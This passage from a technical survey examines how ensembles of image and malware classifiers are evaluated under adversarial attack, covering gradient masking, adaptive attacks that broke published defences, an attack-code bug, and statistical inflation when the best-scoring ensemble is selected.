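Here $A_i(x_j)$ is the version of sample $x_j$ that attack $i$ produces. A single successful attack makes the product zero for that sample.

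Computing this score for one set of weights means training a detector and attacking it with everything on the list, so trying thousands of settings is out of the question. Bayesian optimisation is a way to search with few trials. It begins with a few random settings and fits a Gaussian process to their scores, a statistical model that gives a predicted score $\mu(w)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(w)$ for every untried setting $w$. The next trial is the setting with the highest value of

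$$\mu(w)+\kappa\,\sigma(w)$$

where $\kappa$ controls how much the search favours uncertain settings. If one setting has a predicted score of 80% with an uncertainty of one point and another has 78% with five, then at $\kappa=1$ the search tries the second, because 83 is more than 81. It adds the new score to the data, refits the model and repeats. In one of the paper's searches, where the attacker tuned a blend of four attacks on network traffic, the results had almost levelled off by the 15th trial. The best blend came on the 19th, with two attacks in a ratio of 7 to 3 and a success rate of 99.5%.

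Bayesian optimisation isn't guaranteed to find the best weights in so few trials, and Zhang, Liu and Dong acknowledge that their evidence is empirical. It would be the wrong tool for setting the probability of drawing each member of a randomised ensemble, since the linear program gives an exact answer from the same table. It would be more useful for setting members' weights in an averaged score or a weighted vote, where accuracy jumps as the weights change and the problem isn't convex.

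### What CARE measured

The main experiments used four datasets: network intrusions (CICIDS2017, 19,376 samples), Windows malware (Bodmas, 134,435), spam links on Twitter (TwitterSpam, 422,672) and encrypted traffic from Android malware (CICAndMal2017, 12,163). The authors split the data 3:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. They used the same six attacks for training and testing, three gradient-based (FGSM, C&W and JSMA) and three gradient-free (ZOSGD, BA and HSJA), so these experiments included no test on an unseen attack.

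The study compared the tuned weights with two simpler rules. One weights all attacks equally, and the other trains on whichever attack is strongest for each sample. These are the shares of attacks that failed on Bodmas, with the average added:

| Training | FGSM | C&W | JSMA | ZOSGD | BA | HSJA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.71% | 40.24% | 32.13% | 97.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 63.8% |
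| Strongest attack | 88.59% | 98.2% | 27.03% | 97.3% | 0.6% | 74.77% | 64.4% |
| Tuned weights | 90.99% | 94.89% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 100% | 97.0% |

The better of the two simpler rules depends on whether the goal is a higher average score or a higher lowest score. Training on the strongest attack gives a slightly higher average, but that detector scores 0.6% under BA, while the lowest score with equal weights is 14.71%. On CICIDS2017, both rules averaged 82.8% despite scores of 4.91% and 3.88% under JSMA, while the lowest score with the tuned weights was 98.19%.

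The final test was an "adaptive" attack that blends the six attacks in proportions tuned to the detector. Its result equals the lowest score for any single attack on every dataset and training rule, so the test amounts to the worst single attack. An attacker who could choose a different attack for each sample would normally lower the score further. The results table doesn't include $\mathrm{DSR}_{\text{all}}$, the quantity the method maximises.

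If all six attacks started from the same samples, the individual scores limit the share of samples that a detector can classify correctly under every attack. This share can't exceed the lowest score or fall below 100% minus the sum of the six failure rates. For the tuned weights, it is between 82.3% and 91.0% on Bodmas and between 91.7% and 98.2% on CICIDS2017. Even at the bottom of these ranges, the tuned detector would be far ahead of the other two, whose lowest scores cap them at 14.71% or less on both datasets.

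The results for CICAndMal2017 and TwitterSpam look unreliable. All 18 single-attack scores for CICAndMal2017 differ from the corresponding TwitterSpam scores by a whole number of percentage points, such as 75.75% and 85.75%, or 90.74% and 93.74%. Separate measurements on unrelated data would practically never produce this pattern. At least one of the two sets of figures is therefore probably wrong, and the evidence for CARE has to come from the other two datasets.

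The paper also tested ordinary ensembles without adversarial training, and the results show how much the list of attacks can affect measured robustness. An ensemble of decision trees has no gradient, so the six gradient attacks in that test could not run on it. On CICIDS2017, ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, fooled it 50.85% of the time, while HSJA, which uses only the predicted class, fooled it 99.74% of the time. If ZOO had been the only usable attack on the list, a selection algorithm would have put the ensemble's worst-case accuracy at about 49% when the true figure was close to zero.

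### Extending the list

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang) describes AutoAE, which builds a list of attacks automatically by adding one at a time. This list could replace a hand-picked set of columns. But attacks chosen for their strength against single models would still tend to miss perturbations that moderately harm several members, like the third attack in the two-by-two example.

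A more direct remedy would be to solve the linear program, attack the resulting mixture with an attack designed for its members and probabilities, add the result to the table as a new column, and repeat until new attacks stop lowering the guarantee. This takes more computation than a fixed table, but each round keeps all the earlier perturbations, whereas Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm uses only the latest ones. The quality of the answer would depend on the attack used to generate the columns.

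No later paper seems to have tried to break GaME's mixtures or CARE's detectors, but that is little reassurance, especially for GaME. The randomised pair in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* also looked strong until someone designed an attack for the random draw, and like that pair, GaME's mixtures include members with almost no robustness of their own. A student project, *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Scheduler for Morphence*, comes closer to using a robust pool. It uses game theory to schedule switches between adversarially trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A table for such a pool, with columns for attacks on three or more members, would test the method much better than the mixed pools used so far.

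## Ensembles that passed standard attacks and failed adapted ones

Researchers have tested several other ensembles with attacks designed for the particular defence, which has not yet been done for GaME's mixtures. Accuracy fell sharply in some cases. One randomised ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack that bypassed one of its components. The usual cause is gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist.

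### How an ensemble masks its gradients

Averaging predicted probabilities is enough to cause some masking. With two classes, the gradient of the average probability $\bar p$ of the true class is

$$\nabla \bar p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla \ell_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to the true class and $\ell_i$ is that class's lead in the member's logits. A hesitant member with $p_i=0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, while a member with $p_i=0.9999$ has a weight of about 0.0001. If a trio has one hesitant member and two confident ones, the attack works almost entirely on the hesitant one. Once that member is confidently wrong, its weight is tiny too. The average still gives the right class about 0.67, and rounding can erase what remains of the gradient.

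Yu and colleagues give these saturated outputs as one of two reasons why standard attacks overestimate the robustness of ensembles. The other is that many methods train members to have different gradients, which partly cancel when an attack adds them up. The attack may then fool most members without changing the ensemble's answer. Their own attack, MORA, reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences they tested to 0% or close to it, using pixel changes of at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Both limits are well below the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). Those defences mostly relied on diversity instead of adversarial training.

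Aggregation rules that aren't smooth, such as the median, cause a different problem. The median has a gradient, unlike a majority vote, but the gradient comes from a single member, and a small change to the image can change which member that is.

Randomness misleads both gradient attacks and attacks that rely on output scores. If the ensemble draws a new member or adds new noise for each prediction, successive gradients come from different classifiers. The usual remedy is to average over many draws, and AutoAttack's version for random classifiers averages 20 gradient estimates at each step. But that version contains only gradient attacks, so it has no alternative when the gradients themselves are misleading.

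A search for the highest measured accuracy therefore tends to favour masked candidates. In the earlier example, model D received all the probability because of masking.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences, at least three of which were ensembles. Almost all had already faced adapted attacks by their own designers, so finding such an attack in a paper isn't much reassurance. One ensemble consisted of networks that each sorted the ten classes into two groups, with the combined answers working like an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could move by half its range. That can't be right, since such an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, on which any classifier is right about one time in ten. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the ensemble's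 accuracy to 5% by moving each pixel by at most 0.031 of its range.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) presented a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. The defence uses nearly every source of masking described above.

The classifier makes four copies of the image at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. It adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to the copies and feeds them to one network. A small linear classifier makes a prediction from each of the network's intermediate layers. The researchers had found that an attack on the last layer often leaves the middle layers' predictions intact, so they treated the layers as an ensemble, which they call a self-ensemble.

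To combine the predictions they invented a rule called CrossMax. If $z_{i,c}$ is the logit that predictor $i$ gives to class $c$, the rule computes

$$a_{i,c}=z_{i,c}-\max_{c'}z_{i,c'},\qquad b_{i,c}=a_{i,c}-\max_{i'}a_{i',c}$$

and gives each class the median of its values $b_{i,c}$, or the $k$-th highest for a self-ensemble. The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose three predictors have logits for cat and dog of (4, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 10). Averaging gives dog, because the third predictor is so confident. CrossMax turns the logits into (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−10, 0), whose medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so it gives cat. This is a sensible protection against one confident error. But the median for cat stays at 0 under small changes, so it contributes no gradient, and the median for dog depends only on the second predictor. The gradient therefore gives an attack no information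 about the other two. A large network has dozens of layers, and fresh noise in every run can keep changing which layer supplies the gradient.

These are some of the reported accuracies under AutoAttack's version for random classifiers, at 8/255:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One self-ensemble | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Three, with light adversarial training | 78.13% | 51.28% |
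| Best leaderboard entry at the time | 73.71% | 42.67% |

The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so the standard error is about four points. The paper also gives lower accuracies after the individual attacks. For three self-ensembles on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, the accuracy after both attacks was 37.32%, below the leaderboard's best, while the higher figure of 48.16% would be a record. The higher figure probably comes from running the finished adversarial images through the classifier again with new noise. For a random classifier, this may be the fairer measure of those particular images, since it doesn't count one unlucky draw of noise as a success for the attacker.

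Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking. They pointed out that attacks on their classifier produced changes people could recognise, such as a pear turning into two apples, which seemed to show that the gradients were meaningful. They also replaced the final $k$-th highest value with a plain mean, and much of the robustness remained. The second test is weak evidence against masking because the noise and the rest of CrossMax could still mislead the attack.

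### What adapted attacks left

In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan tested the CrossMax aggregation rule alone, on ten separately trained networks without adversarial training. Under a PGD attack, the CrossMax ensemble had 77.8% accuracy. A plain average of the ten networks had 78.4% on the same images, so the attack had failed to find images that fooled even an undefended ensemble. Jordan then attacked the plain average and tested both ensembles on the resulting images. Accuracy fell to 2.2% with CrossMax and 2.4% with the plain average. For these ten networks, CrossMax had made the attack more difficult but added almost no robustness.

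*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and others, re-evaluated the full defence. It traced the gradient masking to the defence's randomness and aggregation, and used known techniques to bypass both. The paper's corrected version reports that accuracy fell from 61.8% to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100.

The 61.8% is ten points below the original paper's headline figure of 71.88% because the two figures are for different models. The 71.88% is for three large self-ensembles combined, while the re-evaluation used a weaker demonstration version from a public notebook, according to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). On CIFAR-100, the original paper's self-ensembles all scored between 46% and 51%, so the choice of version made little difference to the starting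 figure. Nobody has shown that the 71.88% ensemble falls to 11%, but it uses the same noise and aggregation rule, and I can't see why combining three such self-ensembles would restore robustness that each one lacks.

### A bug in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation had wrongly reported accuracies near zero. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept every pixel within 8/255 of the image it started from, but each new round started from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, and it could have reached 160/255. One image that Fort published had changed by 83/255, more than ten times the limit.

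Fort found the error in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack, and the attack's developers acknowledged it within days. Correcting it raised the accuracies to the 11% and 14% given above, so the main conclusion still held.

In a reply, Fort disputes how weak the defence is. A stronger self-ensemble that used all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack, a result Fort calls preliminary. This is higher than 14% but less than half of the 46% to 48% estimated with AutoAttack, and it comes from the defence's own designer.

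The reply also argues that some of the successful attacks shouldn't count as errors. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes, and most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. If this were common, 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 would be the wrong target for such small pictures, but two images and a restricted list of answers can't establish how common it is. The objection matters less for selection, because all candidates face the same perturbation set.

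An evaluation script can easily catch a bug like this by checking every attack it counts as a success. It can subtract the original image from the altered one to measure the change, and run the classifier on the altered image to confirm the error. These checks are useful for a selection algorithm even if every candidate faces the same faulty attack, because without them the algorithm would rank the candidates at a much larger perturbation size than intended.

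Bugs that make an attack too weak are harder to notice, since a failed attack produces no adversarial example to check. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes such a bug in the evaluation code of a defence that was not an ensemble. Changing a single line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

### Networks with a front end

The ensemble with 90.8% accuracy comes from *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. The paper investigates why a small change to ordinary networks made AutoAttack fail, and doesn't propose the change as a defence.

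They put a small convolutional denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. They then trained only this front end on adversarial inputs, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. The front end's output stayed almost identical to its input, so clean accuracy hardly changed. The design does not appear to block gradients, since every part is differentiable and the front end has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients pass through.

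On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had 88% accuracy under PGD with such a front end and 0% without it. With the front end, accuracy was 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks but only 1% under Square Attack, the suite's gradient-free attack. The full AutoAttack suite would therefore still have shown that the single network was not robust.

Drawing one of three networks at random removed that safeguard. A random draw from three ordinary ResNet-18s without front ends kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD. The random draw stopped Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and the front ends stopped gradient-based attacks, so an ensemble with both kept 70% accuracy under a combination of the two attack types. Its accuracy was 3% under an attack that computed gradients as if the front ends weren't there.

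The 90.8% figure is for ensembles whose underlying classifiers were adversarially trained, and their accuracy didn't fall to zero. The table shows results for three strengths of adversarial training, all with attacks at 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The bypass attack creates its adversarial images against the classifier behind the front end.

| Perturbation size in training | One network, AutoAttack | Random draw of three, AutoAttack | Random draw of three, bypass attack |
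|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack ranks the three ensembles in reverse order of robustness. A selection algorithm that relied on it would choose the first, which is the weakest by a wide margin. For the single networks, AutoAttack's accuracies are too high but the order is right, so the random draw reversed the ranking. The AutoAttack package prints a warning when it detects a random classifier, but the paper describes the warning as easy to miss.

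They gave three reasons for attributing the results to masking:

- As the permitted change grew, the accuracy of networks with front ends fell slowly and never reached zero, even when the attacker could replace the whole image. Ordinary adversarially trained networks lost their accuracy quickly.
- Attacks without gradients did better than attacks with them. Normally it is the other way round. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, PGD left 42% accuracy, and a version that only estimated the gradient from output scores left 53%.
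- Going around the front end broke the networks.

The third is the most direct evidence, because it produces the adversarial inputs that the other attacks missed. The evaluation also included checks for numerical faults that might have explained the results.

### Signs of masking in 2025 and 2026

There seem to be few new re-evaluations of ensemble defences. Apart from Fort's reply, the most recent evidence comes mainly from single models, which show the same signs.

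*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One of them had 78.8% accuracy under PGD with full access to the model, but only 48.8% under a PGD attack with less access, which should have been weaker. An adapted attack reduced its accuracy to about 1%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one small network kept 16% accuracy under a gradient attack that could change every pixel completely, which should have reduced accuracy to zero. The paper attributed this to the cross-entropy loss and concentrated on improving one attack instead of running several with the same fault.

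*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines a network's predictions on several altered copies of each image. The method was robust to AutoAttack images made for a substitute network. The paper limits its claims to attackers of that kind and calls an attacker who knows the whole defence an open challenge, so its results don't measure worst-case accuracy.

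### How far this applies to adversarially trained pools

Masking is usually much milder in adversarially trained networks. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, attacked 29 leading networks from RobustBench. Their attack maximises the gap between the most probable wrong class and the true class,

$$L=\max_{c\neq y}p_c-p_y$$

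measured in probabilities instead of logits. On the top CIFAR-10 networks, adding many more attacks lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with AutoAttack alone. A drop of 50 points, like the one for "Ensemble everything everywhere", would be very surprising in such a network. Even so, a difference of less than a point could still change the order of close candidates.

Adversarially trained models can still have severe gradient masking. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept only the largest activations in each layer and zeroed the rest. A tiny change to the image could switch which activations survived, so the gradient was nearly useless. The network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16% under an attack that averaged over many nearby images to get a smoother gradient. If the attack used in training can't find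 adversarial inputs, the network never learns to resist them, and it can end up less robust than one without the extra component. A pool that includes unusual architectures may well contain such a network.

The larger risk in a pool of conventional networks is that combining them creates masking that none of them had alone. The front-end study's ensembles of diverse networks, mentioned earlier, show this without any front ends. Each draws at random from a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained at the same perturbation size:

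| Perturbation size in training | PGD on the ensemble | AutoAttack on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 64% | 47% |

Under PGD, the three ensembles appear about equally robust, with the middle one slightly ahead. Under AutoAttack, they differ by up to 18 points. The random draw alone was apparently enough to make PGD's results misleading, but not AutoAttack's. Although every member was adversarially trained, an algorithm using this PGD attack to choose among the ensembles would have had almost no information about which was the most robust.

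## How picking the best candidate inflates its measured accuracy

A misleading attack result does more harm when an algorithm compares many candidate ensembles and keeps only the one with the highest score. An ensemble can score highly because it is robust, because the selection attack works poorly on it, or because the test images happen to suit it.

### Three parts of a measured score

The measured robust accuracy of candidate $i$ is the sum of three parts:

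$$\hat a_i=a_i+g_i+e_i$$

Here $a_i$ is its true robust accuracy over all images of the relevant kind, $g_i$ is the attack gap, and $e_i$ is the sampling error from testing on only $n$ images. The gap is never negative. The sampling error can have either sign and averages to zero over many random sets of images.

For one candidate fixed in advance, the sampling error therefore averages to zero. But when the candidate with the highest measured accuracy is picked, one with a large gap or a lucky set of images is more likely to win. The winner's gap and sampling error thus both tend to be above average, even if each test was fair by itself.

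Suppose the three parts vary independently between candidates and follow roughly normal distributions, with standard deviations $\tau$ for true accuracy, $\gamma$ for the gap and $\sigma$ for the sampling error. The share of a candidate's lead over the average score that one should expect to be real is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\gamma^2+\sigma^2}$$

If $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are both one point and the test uses 1,000 images, $\sigma$ is about 1.55 points and the share is 23%. With 10,000 images, the share rises to 45%. It can't exceed 50% even with unlimited images, because more images reduce only $\sigma$.

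### When the attack gap decides the choice

Suppose candidate A has a true robust accuracy of 58% and an attack gap of one point, while B has a true robust accuracy of 50% and a gap of 12 points. Ignoring sampling error, A scores 59% and B scores 62%. The algorithm picks B and reports 62%, although B's true accuracy is eight points lower than A's.

Using more images makes this mistake more likely. With 100 images and independent errors, A would still score higher by chance about one time in three, but with 10,000 images B would almost always score higher.

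The gap affects the choice only if it differs between candidates. If A's gap were also 12 points, A would correctly win, though its score of 70% would be badly inflated. As Cawley and Talbot (2010) explain in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, a biased score can still guide selection well as long as the right candidate scores highest.

The accuracy measured under PGD can change for trivial reasons. Multiplying a network's logits by a positive constant can change it a lot, even though the network's predictions, and therefore its robust accuracy, stay the same. When Croce and Hein divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was almost entirely zero by up to 1,000, PGD's estimate became much more accurate.

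The same problem has affected a network trained with GAIRAT, the adversarial training method from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. When *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied a GAIRAT network's logits by ten before running PGD, accuracy fell from 53.75% to 43.89%. For plain adversarial training and FAT, the attack was strongest with unscaled logits. In a pool with all three networks, ordinary PGD would therefore have overstated the GAIRAT network's accuracy by almost ten points, with no comparable error of this kind for the other two.

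Fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks to save time, can also produce large gaps. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the most robust of four fast methods kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Plain one-step training, another of the four, had the highest clean accuracy (84.89%) but no robustness under AutoAttack.

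A weak attack can reverse the ranking of whole families of networks. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared architectures found by automatic search with ones designed by hand, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The searched architectures did clearly better under FGSM, a one-step attack, but clearly worse under the stronger PGD attack. These networks had no adversarial training, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to pools of adversarially trained models.

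Wu and colleagues provide good evidence on the other side. Among the 6,466 architectures they adversarially trained in the same way, the rankings by FGSM and PGD had a correlation of 0.998. A local search guided by FGSM found networks averaging 48.1% accuracy under PGD, the same as a search guided by PGD. For the same architectures without adversarial training, the correlation was only 0.487.

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so they could miss the same adversarial examples. To check, Wu and colleagues compared PGD with Square Attack at 3/255 on the best network at each of five levels of sparsity (how many connections the architecture leaves out). Square Attack did better only on the sparsest network, by one point, and that network was far too weak to be selected.

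In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) similarly found, across 19,208 configurations, that results from low-compute adversarial training correlated strongly with results from methods that need more compute. So a low-compute test may well be good enough when all candidates come from one training recipe. But gaps are most likely to vary in a pool that mixes training methods, which is where Devvrit and colleagues found the most useful differences.

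### The maximum of 35 noisy scores

If a candidate is correct on a share $p$ of images under attack, the standard error of its score on $n$ images is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.6$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.55 percentage points. If 35 candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the winner's score would be about 3.3 points too high on average, because the largest of 35 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.11 standard deviations above the mean.

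| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation with 1,000 images | Inflation with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 35 (trios from seven) | 2.11 | 3.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 15,504 (fives from twenty) | 3.96 | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. It less than doubles when that number rises from 35 to 15,504, while using ten times as many images cuts it to about a third.

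In this example every candidate is equally good, so the choice does no harm and only the reported accuracy is wrong. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes these two problems. Meta-overfitting is the difference between the winner's score and its true performance. Overtuning occurs when the search finds a truly better candidate and then replaces it with one that merely scores higher. Relative overtuning is the resulting drop in true performance divided by the largest improvement the search had achieved. If a search starts at a true accuracy of 55%, reaches 60% and ends with a candidate at 58%, it has lost two of the five points it gained, a relative overtuning of 0.4.

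### Why shared images and members reduce the inflation

In practice, candidates' errors are correlated because all the candidates are tested on the same images. An unusually hard or easy test set can make the winner's score too low or too high, but it shifts the other candidates' scores too, so it doesn't help one candidate beat another. The ranking depends only on the images where the candidates' results differ.

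If any two of $k$ equally good candidates disagree on a share $d$ of the images, meaning that one is right and the other wrong, the expected inflation is roughly

$$m_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum in standard errors from the table. Independent candidates with 60% accuracy disagree on 48% of images, which gives the 3.3 points above. If they disagree on 12%, the inflation is 1.6 points.

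Trios from a pool of seven models overlap a lot. Each trio shares two members with 12 of the other 34 trios, one member with 18, and none with the remaining four.

Even networks with no shared parts tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that pairs were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Using that agreement rate in the formula would cut the inflation by more than a third. But the study measured the errors of single networks on clean images. Each trio in a selection experiment faces an attack designed for it, which could add disagreements, and nobody seems to have published the agreement rate for robust ensembles.

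### A bound for all candidates and a paired test for two

A guarantee that covers every candidate at once doesn't need to assume anything about their similarity. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that the sampling errors of all $k$ candidates satisfy

$$|e_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, the limit is 1.9 points for 35 candidates and 10,000 images. It rises to 6.0 points with only 1,000 images, and to 2.6 points with 15,504 candidates and the original 10,000 images.

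The candidates must be fixed independently of the test images, but an algorithm can use earlier scores to decide which candidate to visit next, as long as $k$ counts every candidate it could have reached. A search that can keep or drop each of twenty models has over a million possible ensembles, and the limit becomes 3.0 points. Mania and colleagues note that selectively combining $k$ models can bias a test by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, much more than the $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$ for $k$ models chosen in advance. The two rates are consistent because $k$ models have $2^k$ subsets, and $\ln(2^k)$ is proportional to $k$.

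The bound does not cover the attack gap. Since the gap can only raise a score, a candidate's true robust accuracy is at most its score plus the limit, but there is no matching lower bound.

For two particular candidates, a paired test is much more sensitive. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only the first candidate withstands its attack, and $c$ the number on which only the second does. Images where both succeed or both fail carry no information about the difference. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

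$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. This is McNemar's test. When there are only a few disagreements, exact coin-toss probabilities are better than this approximation.

Suppose two candidates score 61% and 60% on the same 10,000 images. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.69 points, so the 1-point gap could plausibly be chance. But if exactly one candidate is correct on only 400 of the images, the first on 250 and the second on 150, a paired comparison gives $z = 5$, and the gap is very unlikely to be chance.

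### Which differences between the top trios are real?

The three best trios in Devvrit and colleagues' paper scored 59.84%, 59.78% and 59.42%. The paper doesn't report how many test images these scores are based on or how many the trios disagreed on, so readers can't run the paired test from the published figures. But they can calculate how similar the trios would have to be for each difference to be statistically significant.

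The next table assumes all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and includes TRADES-AWP, the best single network:

| Comparison | Difference in images | Most disagreements at which $z$ reaches 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 59.84% and 59.78% | 6 | 9 |
| 59.78% and 59.42% | 36 | 337 |
| 59.84% and 59.42% | 42 | 459 |
| 59.84% and TRADES-AWP, 57.60% | 224 | any number |

The order of the first two trios is essentially arbitrary. For it to be meaningful, the two trios would have to give the same result on all but a handful of images, even though one contains the PGD-trained network where the other has TRADES+SAT.

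The first and third trios share two members, so they could conceivably disagree on fewer than 4.6% of images. However, the first trio was picked for this comparison because it scored highest of 35. A simple correction for comparing it with 34 others raises the required $z$ to about 3.18, and the difference would then be significant only if the two trios disagreed on at most 174 images. The data therefore don't support ranking the top three. The second attack, based on FAB, put them in the same order, but that isn't independent confirmation if it used the same images. The scores are averages of two to four runs, but repeated runs don't remove the error from the choice of images.

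The lead over TRADES-AWP is better supported. On 10,000 images, it would remain statistically significant even after correcting for 35 comparisons, unless the trio and the TRADES-AWP network disagreed more often than two candidates with independent errors would. If the scores came from about 4,500 images, the number used to rank the trios, the lead would remain significant after the correction only if the two disagreed on at most about 22% of images.

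All of this concerns sampling error. If the vote's attack gap was 2.24 points larger than TRADES-AWP's, the trio has no real advantage, and no significance test on these scores could detect that.

### Over-fitting in model selection

Researchers have studied the sampling part of this problem for decades outside adversarial robustness. Cawley and Talbot demonstrated it with a small artificial classification task whose true error they could calculate. They drew 1,000 training sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's settings on each set by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

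On most of 13 standard datasets, a classifier with a separate adjustable scale for each input feature had a significantly higher test error than a version with a single scale. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so it could never be worse if tuned perfectly. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had the better selection score, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. Tuning a separate weight for each ensemble member creates a similar opportunity to overfit the images used for selection.

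Cawley and Talbot also measured how much a test underestimates a classifier's error when the test data were already used to choose its settings. With only two settings to tune, the estimated error was too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. In another common procedure, the bias differed significantly between two classifiers on five of the datasets, so we can't assume that it cancels out when every classifier is evaluated with the same flawed procedure.

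An inflated score does not always lead to a seriously worse choice. Schneider and colleagues re-analysed several large collections of tuning runs, excluding runs where tuning barely improved the true result. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% ended with a candidate worse than the first one tried.

Two studies of automated machine learning come closer to the selection problem because they combine models already trained by a system, though neither involves adversarial training or attacks. Purucker and Beel (2023), in *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML*, compared two ways to choose weights for pools of 2 to 24 models on 71 datasets. Greedy selection adds one model at a time and can add the same model repeatedly. CMA-ES samples many sets of weights and moves towards the better ones, and its weights could take any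 value, including negative ones.

CMA-ES over-fitted badly when it optimised ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks examples of a class above the rest. On two-class problems, its average rank among three methods was 1.02 on the validation data but 1.83 on the test data, where greedy selection overtook it. When it optimised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, CMA-ES ranked first on both the validation and test data.

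To reduce over-fitting, Purucker and Beel restricted the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and rounded them to steps of about one fiftieth, which removed many models from the ensemble. CMA-ES then matched or beat greedy selection on ROC AUC. The probabilities used to draw models in a randomised ensemble are already non-negative and sum to one, so they leave less room for over-fitting than unrestricted weights do.

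*Q(D)O-ES* (2023) also identifies poor generalisation from validation to test data as the main difficulty in choosing ensembles this way. It suggests the cause may be the small size of the validation set, which was a third of the training data.

### Checkpoints and settings chosen under attack

Adversarial training itself requires choosing which checkpoint (a saved version of the network) to keep. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this choice can substantially affect robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network's error under PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

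Choosing a checkpoint on the test images added little inflation in one comparison by Rice and colleagues. The best checkpoint on the test set had an error of 46.7%, and one chosen on separate validation images had an error of 46.9%. The formula above would also predict a small effect, because successive checkpoints are similar and the test set is large. Both errors were measured with PGD, so they can't be used to measure an attack gap.

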